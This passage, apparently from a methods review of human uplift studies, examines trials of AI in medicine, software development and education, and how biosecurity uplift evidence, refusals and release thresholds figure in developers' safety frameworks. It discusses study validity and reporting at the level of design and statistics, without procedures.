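Other trials found clear benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model, and nearly all had used one before. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores for managing patients by 6.5 points.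 Experience with AI might explain some of why these results differ from those of Goh and colleagues, but the tasks, the scoring and the participants' medical knowledge differed too.

Members of the public have more to gain because they know less medicine. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Each participant then saw advice from a randomly assigned adviser, either ChatGPT or the symptom-assessment app Ada, and chose again.

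| Adviser | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

People who saw Ada's advice improved a lot but still did slightly worse than the app alone, which chose correctly in 19 of the 27 cases (70%). Poor prompting by participants can't explain why ChatGPT didn't help, because the researchers wrote the prompt and showed participants the reply. ChatGPT's advice may have been little better than participants' own judgment, since the team had earlier found that the language models that beat laypeople at these decisions did so only slightly. In separate interviews, some users complained of generic answers and too much information.

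These participants were also stand-ins. They imagined someone else's symptoms in a study that took about four minutes and paid an extra €0.06 for a correct final decision. A person with real chest pain would probably read the advice more carefully.

It is still unclear whether training closes the gap between a model and its users. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that doctors scored higher when they used AI after a course in it than before the course. The doctors were volunteers, and the study had no randomly assigned control group that went without the course, so it can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of using AI or taking a second test.

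### Does uneven skill bias a trial?

In a randomised trial, participants' skill with AI doesn't bias the estimate on average, because it can't influence who gets AI. Paskov and colleagues warn that variation in this skill may act as a confounder if researchers don't control for it or if it is unevenly distributed, but a confounder has to influence both who gets the treatment and how well they do. The arms may still differ in skill by chance, but the confidence interval already allows for that.

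The effect of such an imbalance is usually small. In a trial of 100 people, half of them practised AI users, the AI arm might by chance get 28 practised users instead of 25. If practised users do 20 percentage points better than beginners when both have AI, and no better without it, the imbalance raises the AI arm's success rate by 1.2 points. That is small compared with the confidence interval, which in a trial of this size extends about 17 points either side of the estimate. Some practitioners suggested randomising practised users and beginners separately, which removes most of the imbalance.

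Variation in skill alone doesn't bias the results, but dropout can, for instance if beginners find the chatbot frustrating and leave the AI arm.

Paskov and colleagues' warning about external validity is more important. If AI helps practised users more than beginners, the average uplift depends on how many of each take part. Even a perfectly run trial of beginners could then badly underestimate the uplift for practised attackers.

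### Reweighting to another population

When researchers know the uplift in each group, they can estimate the average for a different mix of people. Suppose AI raises success by 15 percentage points among beginners and 35 points among practised users. A trial in which 80% of participants are beginners would find an average uplift of 19 points:

(0.80 × 15) + (0.20 × 35) = 19

If only 30% of the population of concern are beginners, the average there is 29 points:

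(0.30 × 15) + (0.70 × 35) = 29

Both numbers are correct, but for different populations. The second number is valid only if practised users in the trial gain as much as practised users in the target population. If the trial's practised users are students and the target's are professional programmers, the 35 points may not carry over.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. In a trial of 100 people, only 20 would be practised users, 10 in each arm, and the reweighted estimate would depend mostly on them. The confidence interval would widen from about ±18 points to about ±28. Researchers who know in advance which population matters should recruit more participants who resemble it.

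In the study by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 changed scores by −0.5 points among the 29 doctors who had used it less than monthly and by +5 points among the 21 who had used it more often. If 90% of doctors were frequent users, the average effect would be about 4.5 points instead of the study's 2. But that estimate would be more uncertain, with an approximate confidence interval from −6 to 15, and the data don't establish that frequent users gained more.

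Reweighting a trial's results cannot make up for having no participants like the people of concern. Suppose the target population is 30% beginners, 50% practised users without laboratory training and 20% practised users with it, and the trial included nobody from the last group. The first two groups contribute 22 points to the population's average uplift, and the trained group contributes 0.2 times an unknown uplift. If 20% of the trained group would succeed without AI, and AI does not lower their success rate, their uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 80 points, so the population average could be anywhere from 22 to 38 points. If everyone in the target population had laboratory training, the trial would provide no direct estimate of their uplift.

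One practitioner suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies, and researchers could give the agents the profiles of people they can't recruit. These pilots could expose a badly designed task, but Paskov and colleagues caution that the agents may not behave as people do. For example, how long a simulated attacker persists would depend on what the researchers had assumed about attackers.

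Malicious intent will always be missing from the sample, but it may affect uplift mostly through things researchers can vary, such as how long people work, how many times they try and how hard they push when a model refuses. A trial could vary these among volunteers and measure how much the uplift changes. It would still need volunteers with the right training, because a bonus would not give students a virologist's expertise, even if it made them try harder.

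## Do the effects carry over to workplaces, classrooms and later models?

Reweighting can adjust a result for a different mix of people, but not for a different kind of work. Suppose a programmer spends ten hours on a feature, four writing the code and six planning it, testing it and getting it approved. An AI that halves the writing time cuts the total to eight hours, a saving of 20%. Other programmers will save 20% only if several things stay the same.

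Whether an effect carries over depends partly on how the AI produced it. If the AI saved time by explaining an unfamiliar programming language, it will do little for someone who has used that language for years. The effect also depends on how much of the job the AI speeds up. If planning, testing and approval take 36 hours of a 40-hour job at a bank, saving two hours of writing code shortens the job by only 5%. Incentives affect how people use the tool. A trial participant who earns a bonus for speed stops when the code works, while an employee whose manager counts submissions may use AI to produce more of them. The tool may also differ. An AI that runs tests as well as writing code would shorten testing too, so a trial of a simpler tool would underestimate its effect.

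### From written code to released software

In an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, published in 2023, Peng and colleagues gave programmers one short task, writing a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time. Because the researchers assigned Copilot at random, this is good evidence of its effect on that task. But nobody had to review the code, fit it into an existing product or maintain it, so the experiment couldn't show how much more software a company would release.

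*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to measure output at six stages. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, a pull request is a request to have changes accepted into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table shows the average change in output 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool.

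| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

The study's main figures, a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases, are the sums of the commits row and the releases row, respectively. The effects of autocomplete come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the other effects come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The release total includes nothing for agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rise by 145%, which is still nearly five times the rise in releases.

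The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes, which can be much larger than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined output grows by only 11%. (Demirer and colleagues use this example but put the second figure at 5%, because they divide the average increase by the two developers' total.)

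None of these developers was randomly assigned to use AI. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. They took controls from the previous year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The comparison isolates the effect of AI only if the adopters' output would have changed as their controls' did had they not adopted it. That is doubtful if people try new tools when they are starting a busy project.

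As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. Long-run commits were 14% higher after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, which they treat as no effect, and 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool. Both figures are far below the 109% for supervised agents but closer to the 36% for autocomplete. The autocomplete estimate has better outside support, because earlier randomised field experiments found a gain of about 26%. For agents, the randomised evidence that Demirer and colleagues cite is METR's 2025 trial, which found a slowdown.

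### Why gains shrink on the way to users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and ρ reflects how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, and a ρ this low means extra code is a poor substitute for people's effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 55% more files, compared with 51% in the data. Applying the formula four more times gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise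 releases by only about 9%.

This shows how a bottleneck could produce the pattern, but it doesn't prove that one did. The researchers fitted two values to only five results and assumed that those values are the same at every stage. They also held human effort fixed, which rules out the obvious response that developers would use the time they save writing code to review and test more of it.

Part of the decline may come from comparing different people. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about a quarter of those who adopted autocomplete. These developers were probably more active than average, and supervised agents raised commits by 62% among the most active developers, compared with 217% among the least active. Demirer and colleagues report that the decline appears at every level of earlier activity, so the difference in developers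 is unlikely to be the main explanation. A more direct test would compare commits and releases among the same developers.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. Without a comparison group, these trends can't establish what AI caused.

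The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6%.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

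That figure compares before with after, so it includes everything else that changed at the company. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on developers having started to use AI at different times. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

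The researchers' main estimate, 1.46, combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further gain of about 31% associated with accumulated use. The jump can be interpreted as causal if the developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The larger gain, as He and colleagues acknowledge, is only an association, because productive developers also build up AI-written code faster. The 1.46 is therefore less certain than it looks, even for this one company.

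Developers who already use AI can also be misleading controls. Suppose team A starts using AI in January, and its output rises from 110 to 130 in the second half of the year as its members learn to use it better. Team B starts in July, and its output rises from 100 to 110 over the same period. An analyst who treats A as the control, because its AI use didn't change in July, will subtract A's gain of 20 from B's gain of 10 and conclude that AI lowered B's output by 10, although it helped both teams.

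Two newer methods avoid this by using only people who haven't started yet as controls. When He and colleagues applied them, the average effect of adoption fell from 42% in their simplest model to 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These estimates may be too low, because comparing developers within the same month removes any gain that reached everyone at once, such as from a better AI model.

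The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though developers could have met the company's target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But longer pull requests aren't necessarily more useful, since AI can write wordy code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in the number of pull requests.

The clearest sign of a bottleneck was in code review. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. A company that must have a person check every change couldn't relieve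 the bottleneck this way and would probably gain less.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had received no outside review or comment, and that pull requests made with AI closed faster than others. At He's company, by contrast, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval.

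Even within the company, the gain depended on the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but the 12% rise in older ones was not statistically significant. That fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, long-established projects. The company also put no limit on AI spending, which for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry. That is reasonable for companies using the same tools in the same period, but better tools could produce larger gains.

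### Doing well with AI and learning from it

An employer may care only about what people produce with AI, and an attacker can keep using it throughout an attack. Schools also need to know what students can do without it. In the Turkish maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT raised practice scores but lowered scores on a later exam without AI. *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (The Hechinger Report, 2024) reports that students didn't think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, and that those given a tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

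Researchers can sometimes detect this kind of harm without giving anyone AI. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes a study of an American maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students could easily paste text questions into a chatbot, but not questions based on graphs. After the release, they spent less time practising text questions than graph questions, and their supervised test scores on text questions fell relative to their scores on graph questions. Another cause could explain this only if it affected one kind of question and not the other.

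*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of an AI tutor in ordinary teaching at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 students and randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add the tutor to their course websites or to teach without it. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructors chose. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports the drop as 4.12 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students.

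Across all courses the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to zero or slightly above. The trial is less precise than its number of students would suggest, because the researchers randomised instructors, and 30 instructors can easily differ by chance in how they teach and grade. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of these differences, which is a good reason to prefer the 0.37 estimate, but it also leaves fewer instructors to compare.

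Only about 15% of the students with access opened the tutor. If they accounted for the whole drop of 4.12 points, they would have lost an average of about 28 points each, which is hard to believe. Either access also affected students who never used the tutor, or chance differences between instructors explain part of the result. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the tutor may have led students to think AI was acceptable and to use other chatbots. Instructors could also have changed how they taught. If either happened, the correction for partial use described earlier would not work.

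Final grades are an imperfect measure of ability without AI because instructors set them and can include homework and participation. Recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so if an instructor counted it, grades could fall even if students learned just as much. The Turkish teacher trial avoided grading differences by using external exams, as The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* notes.

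Researchers have found benefits when students had more reason to use an AI tutor. At Harvard, 194 physics students took one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in class. They averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Fischer, Rau and Rilke found that access to a tutor raised test performance by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. These results are compatible with Maryland's, because a short, structured lesson or a reward for learning gives students a reason to work with the tutor that an optional link on a course website doesn't.

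### Opposite results from the same researcher?

Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school pupils in 2025–26. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Half the pupils reached that level of use.

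In Maryland, Liu and colleagues compared classes that had access to the tutor with classes that didn't, whether or not the students with access used it. The Arizona study used a standardised test, which is probably a better measure of what pupils learned than Maryland's course grades. But it compared pupils who used the tutor regularly with other pupils, and the regular users may have been keener on maths to begin with, so it can't show that the tutor caused the higher scores. The organisation that commissioned the Arizona study hopes to fund a randomised trial.

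In November, Stanford's AI Hub for Education (2026) reviewed 52 studies that randomised participants or used another design meant to isolate cause and effect. In general, students learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice problems than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that only 10 of the studies involved American schools. The review covers research published up to June 2026, so it doesn't include the Maryland trial, which appeared in October.

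An earlier version of the review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had only 20 studies but found a similar split. Students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Teachers' time savings don't always benefit students, much as extra code doesn't always reach users. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports that AI can save teachers time and improve their feedback, but that evidence of students learning more is harder to find.

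A single average effect would misrepresent these mixed results, because an average across very different uses of AI doesn't estimate the effect of any of them. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 papers that each pooled the results of many studies and concluded that AI improves learning. O'Neill found that all 14 failed basic standards. One combined a study of primary-school physical education with one of simulations for medical students.

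### Which results go out of date?

The GPT-4o model behind the tutor was more than two years old when the Maryland paper appeared. Three major models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, while He and colleagues were tracking the company they studied. A trial that takes a year to run and publish will often have tested a model that people no longer use, on participants with less experience of AI than people have now.

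The size of an effect goes out of date fastest. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Claude Code's effect on their commits declined and then levelled off during 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November. METR estimated a slowdown for experienced developers in its first trial and a possible speedup in its second.

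It is hard to tell whether such changes come from better models or more practice. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation, partly because the effect of autocomplete didn't grow over a period when its model stayed the same. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with use, but couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of new models. When they tested an invented model release date in August 2025, they found an effect as large as at the real release dates.

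Looking only at early adopters doesn't solve this problem, because on any date they have all had about the same amount of practice. The sudden rise after Opus 4.5 suggests that the model caused it, since people usually learn gradually. Researchers could test this by randomly keeping some experienced users on the old model for a few weeks after a release. A company adopting AI now should expect to wait months for much of the gain if practice matters most, but could get much of it almost at once if the model does.

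Explanations can go out of date as well. In the 2023 Turkish maths experiment, ChatGPT answered only half the problems correctly and used the wrong method on 42% of them. The researchers gave the tutoring version the correct solutions, so its advantage may have come partly from accuracy as well as hints. A more accurate model would mislead students less, but it would also make copying answers a more reliable way to finish the practice, so the harm to learning could shrink or grow. Similarly, 2026 models avoid some of the cloning mistakes that misled novices in Active Site's trial.

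Bottlenecks tend to last longer, because a better model doesn't by itself give people more time to review code or provide laboratory equipment. But bottlenecks can still shift. At He's company, automated review overtook human review within months of the target's announcement. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between written and released code to narrow if AI takes over later stages.

Measurement failures can outlast other validity problems because better models don't fix them. If a practice score includes the AI's work, it doesn't measure what a student can do alone. Similarly, a count of pull requests doesn't measure whether anyone needed the software.

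In misuse studies, a finding that novices succeeded is more likely to hold for later models than a finding that they failed. If novices could complete a task with a 2025 model, similar novices can probably complete it with a better one, unless the developer has added safeguards, whereas a better model might let those who failed succeed. This applies to performance with AI, not to uplift, which is measured against a baseline that can also change.

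### Keeping the evidence current

The most direct remedy is to repeat the same trial with each new generation of models, but measuring a change in uplift takes more people than measuring uplift itself. In the invented example from the start, a trial needs nearly 300 people per arm to reliably detect a rise from 20% to 30%. Suppose a later model raises success to 40%, doubling uplift from 10 points to 20. Researchers would need about 600 people per arm in each of two separate trials to detect that change by comparing them.

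Researchers could do better by including the old model as an extra arm in the new trial. Comparing 40% directly with 30% takes about 350 people per arm, and the participants and conditions are the same for both models. This works only if the developer keeps the old model available. For long laboratory trials, even 350 people per arm is unrealistic, so researchers will have to either settle for detecting only large changes or repeat only the steps where AI is most likely to matter.

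Many companies are going to introduce AI anyway, so they could produce useful evidence more cheaply. If a company with 40 teams can't train them all at once, it could randomly choose ten to start each quarter. The teams still waiting would be a fair comparison, and nobody would have to give up AI permanently. A random order would have avoided the problem at He's company, where developers chose when to start and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

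A staggered roll-out allows a comparison only until the last teams get AI. If gains take nine months to build up, a roll-out that finishes in three will miss most of them. Each team also needs to review its own code. Otherwise, teams with AI could slow down the waiting teams by sending them too many pull requests to review, which would make AI look better than it is. The company should avoid making its outcome measure a target, and should record what happens after the code is written, including reviews, defects and customer use. When a new model arrives, the company could stagger access to that too.

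Benchmarks are the quickest way to keep up with new models, since testers can run them on the day of release. To forecast uplift from a benchmark score, researchers would need trials of several models with different scores. Suppose models scoring 40 and 60 gave uplifts of 5 and 15 points. A straight line through these results predicts an uplift of 30 points for a model scoring 90. But if only a quarter of novices have the manual skill to finish the task, success can't exceed 25%, so uplift can't reach 30 points.

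Such a forecast can also be too low. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of software production to autocomplete, then used it to predict the effects of supervised agents from the amount of code those agents produced. The model predicted about 20% more pull requests, but the measured increase was 65%, because agents also help with later stages of production that autocomplete doesn't.

Benchmarks are therefore better for deciding when to run another trial than for replacing one. They are most useful when they test the steps that stopped people in the previous trial. After Active Site's trial, for example, a model that reliably chose the right DNA for cloning would be a good reason to test novices again, even if its overall biology score had hardly changed.

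## How should uplift results be reported and used in decisions about AI?

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model before anyone could finish a long trial of it. OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and released the model 22 days later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). By comparison, Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory. So although developers' release policies refer to uplift, much of the evidence behind a release decision comes from tests of the model working alone.

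### What the thresholds require

Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do to the precautions it needs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections, and explains how Google will test for them. Gupta and colleagues compared several frameworks and found that most share the concern that a model could give non-experts expert-level instruction, materially improve their chances of success, and let them reliably make and use a weapon.

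McCaslin and colleagues note that testing for dangerous capabilities is also a key part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming among the possible testing methods.

When the evidence is unclear, the decision can depend on how a developer words its threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Google took a similar position on Gemini 4 Argon in 2026, concluding that it "cannot rule out" the unprotected model approaching the first critical level for biological uplift (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Under this standard, a small or noisy study leads to more caution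 because it rules out less.

Amazon's threshold has the opposite effect, because it counted only statistically significant improvements of a certain size. A small or noisy study is less likely to detect these, so weak evidence makes release easier. When the radiological results crossed the threshold, Amazon retrained the model, updated its content filters and tested again, and the model no longer crossed it. This is an unusually clear example of a human trial changing a model before release. But a model could fall just short of the threshold and still give substantial help.

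OpenAI used a different kind of evidence for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability High, one level below the maximum, after it passed the thresholds on three of four tests. One of the tests measured knowledge relevant to biological risk.

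| | Amazon's trial | OpenAI's knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 527 non-experts | The model alone |
| Time allowed | One day of planning, or two for people who also revised their plans | 32 attempts per question |
| Comparison | People with a search engine | A fixed score |
| Threshold | A significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, in both writing and revising | 80%, as an indication of High capability |
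| Result | Exceeded for radiological plans only | 85.0%, counting refusals as correct |

GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Before that adjustment, it scored 78.3%. GPT-6 Astra has identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but it refused more questions and scored 63.3%. A model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly, so counting refusals as correct is sensible when estimating the upper limit of its knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company also tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Neither practice measures what a novice would achieve with the model.

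OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology evaluations, none of which appears to be a human trial. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the same High rating in November. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights three unfamiliar tests, all of which tested the model without human participants. The model had to predict which hypotheses unpublished experiments would support, invent methods for computational biology, and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests are more relevant to experts and autonomous agents than to novices.

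A report may also claim "uplift" that no one has measured. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* credits the model with "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Unless comparable experts attempted the same tasks without the model, this is a judgement of the model's usefulness rather than an estimate of its effect on experts' performance.

### From a ratio to a risk

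Suppose AI raises success from 1% to 3% in one trial and from 20% to 60% in another. A system card could describe either result as threefold uplift.

| | 1% to 3% | 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Difference | 2 points | 40 points |
| People given AI per extra success | 50 | 2.5 |
| Expected successes in ten attempts | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2 to 6 |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 10% to 26% | 89% to over 99.9% |

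A rise in success rate from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold, but the second produces twenty times as many extra successes. The smaller rise can still matter more. If a single success would be a catastrophe and ten people will each try once, the rise from 1% to 3% adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The rise from 20% to 60% adds about 11, because at least one of the ten would probably have succeeded anyway.

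Both results could describe the same AI. Suppose it raises the share of people who can complete a laboratory procedure from 20% to 60%, and one in twenty of those who complete it could carry out the rest of an attack. The chance of a successful attack then rises from 1% to 3%. Both figures triple, but only because we assumed that the AI doesn't help with the later stages. If it also doubled the chance of getting through those stages, the overall chance would rise from 1% to 6%.

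Reports should give the success rate in each arm so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference. (Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 for novices' written plans compares marks, so it doesn't show how much more likely the novices were to succeed.) Estimating risk also requires judging how many people would try, how many would get through the untested stages and how much harm they would do. AI might also encourage more people to try. If ten attempts with a 1% chance of success each became twenty with a 3% chance each, expected successes would rise sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6. A trial can't detect the extra attempts, because researchers give everyone the task.

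### What forecasters concluded from the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, conducted before the results of Active Site's trial were known. Respondents predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

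| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but mainly because they overestimated novices in general. The gap between their two medians was 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. Comparisons between the groups are imprecise because there were only 17 virologists.

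The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

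Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points amount to 400 more expected deaths in one year.

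The trial's results can show whether the forecasts of novices' success were accurate, but there is no comparable check on the outbreak estimates. A year without an outbreak in 2028 would be only 1.005 times as likely under a forecast of 0.2% as under one of 0.7%, so it would barely favour the lower forecast. The survey shows that forecasters consider the trial relevant, and how relevant, but it can't establish that they are right. Parry and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that it shows the trial captures an important part of biological risk.

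Forecasters who predicted the trial well may not predict outbreaks well. The 15 who did best on the trial gave a lower median outbreak risk, 0.18%, but their estimates overlapped heavily with everyone else's. In the full group, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so most of the disagreement came from things the trial didn't measure. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen both the trial's result and each other's estimates. Showing the result to everyone and the other estimates to a random half would have separated their effects.

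The hypothetical results also make it hard to isolate the effect of novice skill, because someone asked to assume that AI helps 25% of novices succeed may reasonably infer that AI has become more useful to experts too.

The median forecast for a 2026 repeat of the trial was that 7% of participants would succeed with AI, which would be almost no uplift. This forecast came before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled the original participants, so it may now be too low. Such forecasts are most useful when decision-makers record, before a trial, how each possible result would change their view, because this makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

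### Which way is a study likely to be wrong?

The table shows which way the main threats to validity are likely to bias the results of misuse studies. "Real uplift" here means AI's effect on the people of concern when they attempt the real activity.

| Threat | Likely effect on measured uplift | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Controls secretly use AI | Understates real uplift | Both arms get some of the benefit |
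| The AI arm shares tips with controls | Understates it | Competition for equipment could have the opposite effect |
| Participants use AI less skilfully than attackers would | Understates it | They miss help that the model could give |
| The model refuses requests that attackers could get past | Understates it | The result may still be right for ordinary users |
| Graders reward fluent writing | Overstates it | Scores improve more than ability does |
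| Controls have fewer tools than people have outside the study | Overstates it | The comparison may still suit a question about AI as a whole |
| Only small trials with significant results get attention | Overstates it | Only unusually large estimates reach significance |
| The task leaves out stages of the activity | Either | AI may help more or less with the missing stages |
| Students stand in for attackers | Either | Motivation and training change both success rates |
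| Participants drop out | Either | It depends on who leaves each arm |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Either | They may try harder or give up sooner |
| The model changes during or after the study | Either | New versions may be more capable, or refuse more |

A developer who cites a null result as reassurance should first address the threats to validity that could hide uplift, such as participants' inexperience with AI. If someone cites higher grades for attack plans as evidence of danger, they should first address whether AI raised the grades by making the writing more fluent rather than by making the plans better.

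Threats to validity that bias a result in opposite directions may not cancel out. Suppose a study finds an uplift of 10 points, but contamination may have hidden up to 5 more and generous grading may have added up to 8. Chance aside, the real uplift could be anywhere from 2 to 15 points. Researchers could publish this range beside the usual confidence interval, which covers only chance.

### What a report should contain

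McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the threat being tested, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what baseline was used, and how the results were interpreted. Developers should also disclose what evidence would have overturned their conclusion, how long they had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. These details help outsiders decide how far to trust the results.

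A report should also give the testing conditions for every model, because readers can't otherwise catch mismatches between them. In October, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original score came from a run with web search, while the models in the comparison had none.

STREAM deals with the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item after running a poor test. Its guidance on uplift studies is preliminary and appears in an appendix.

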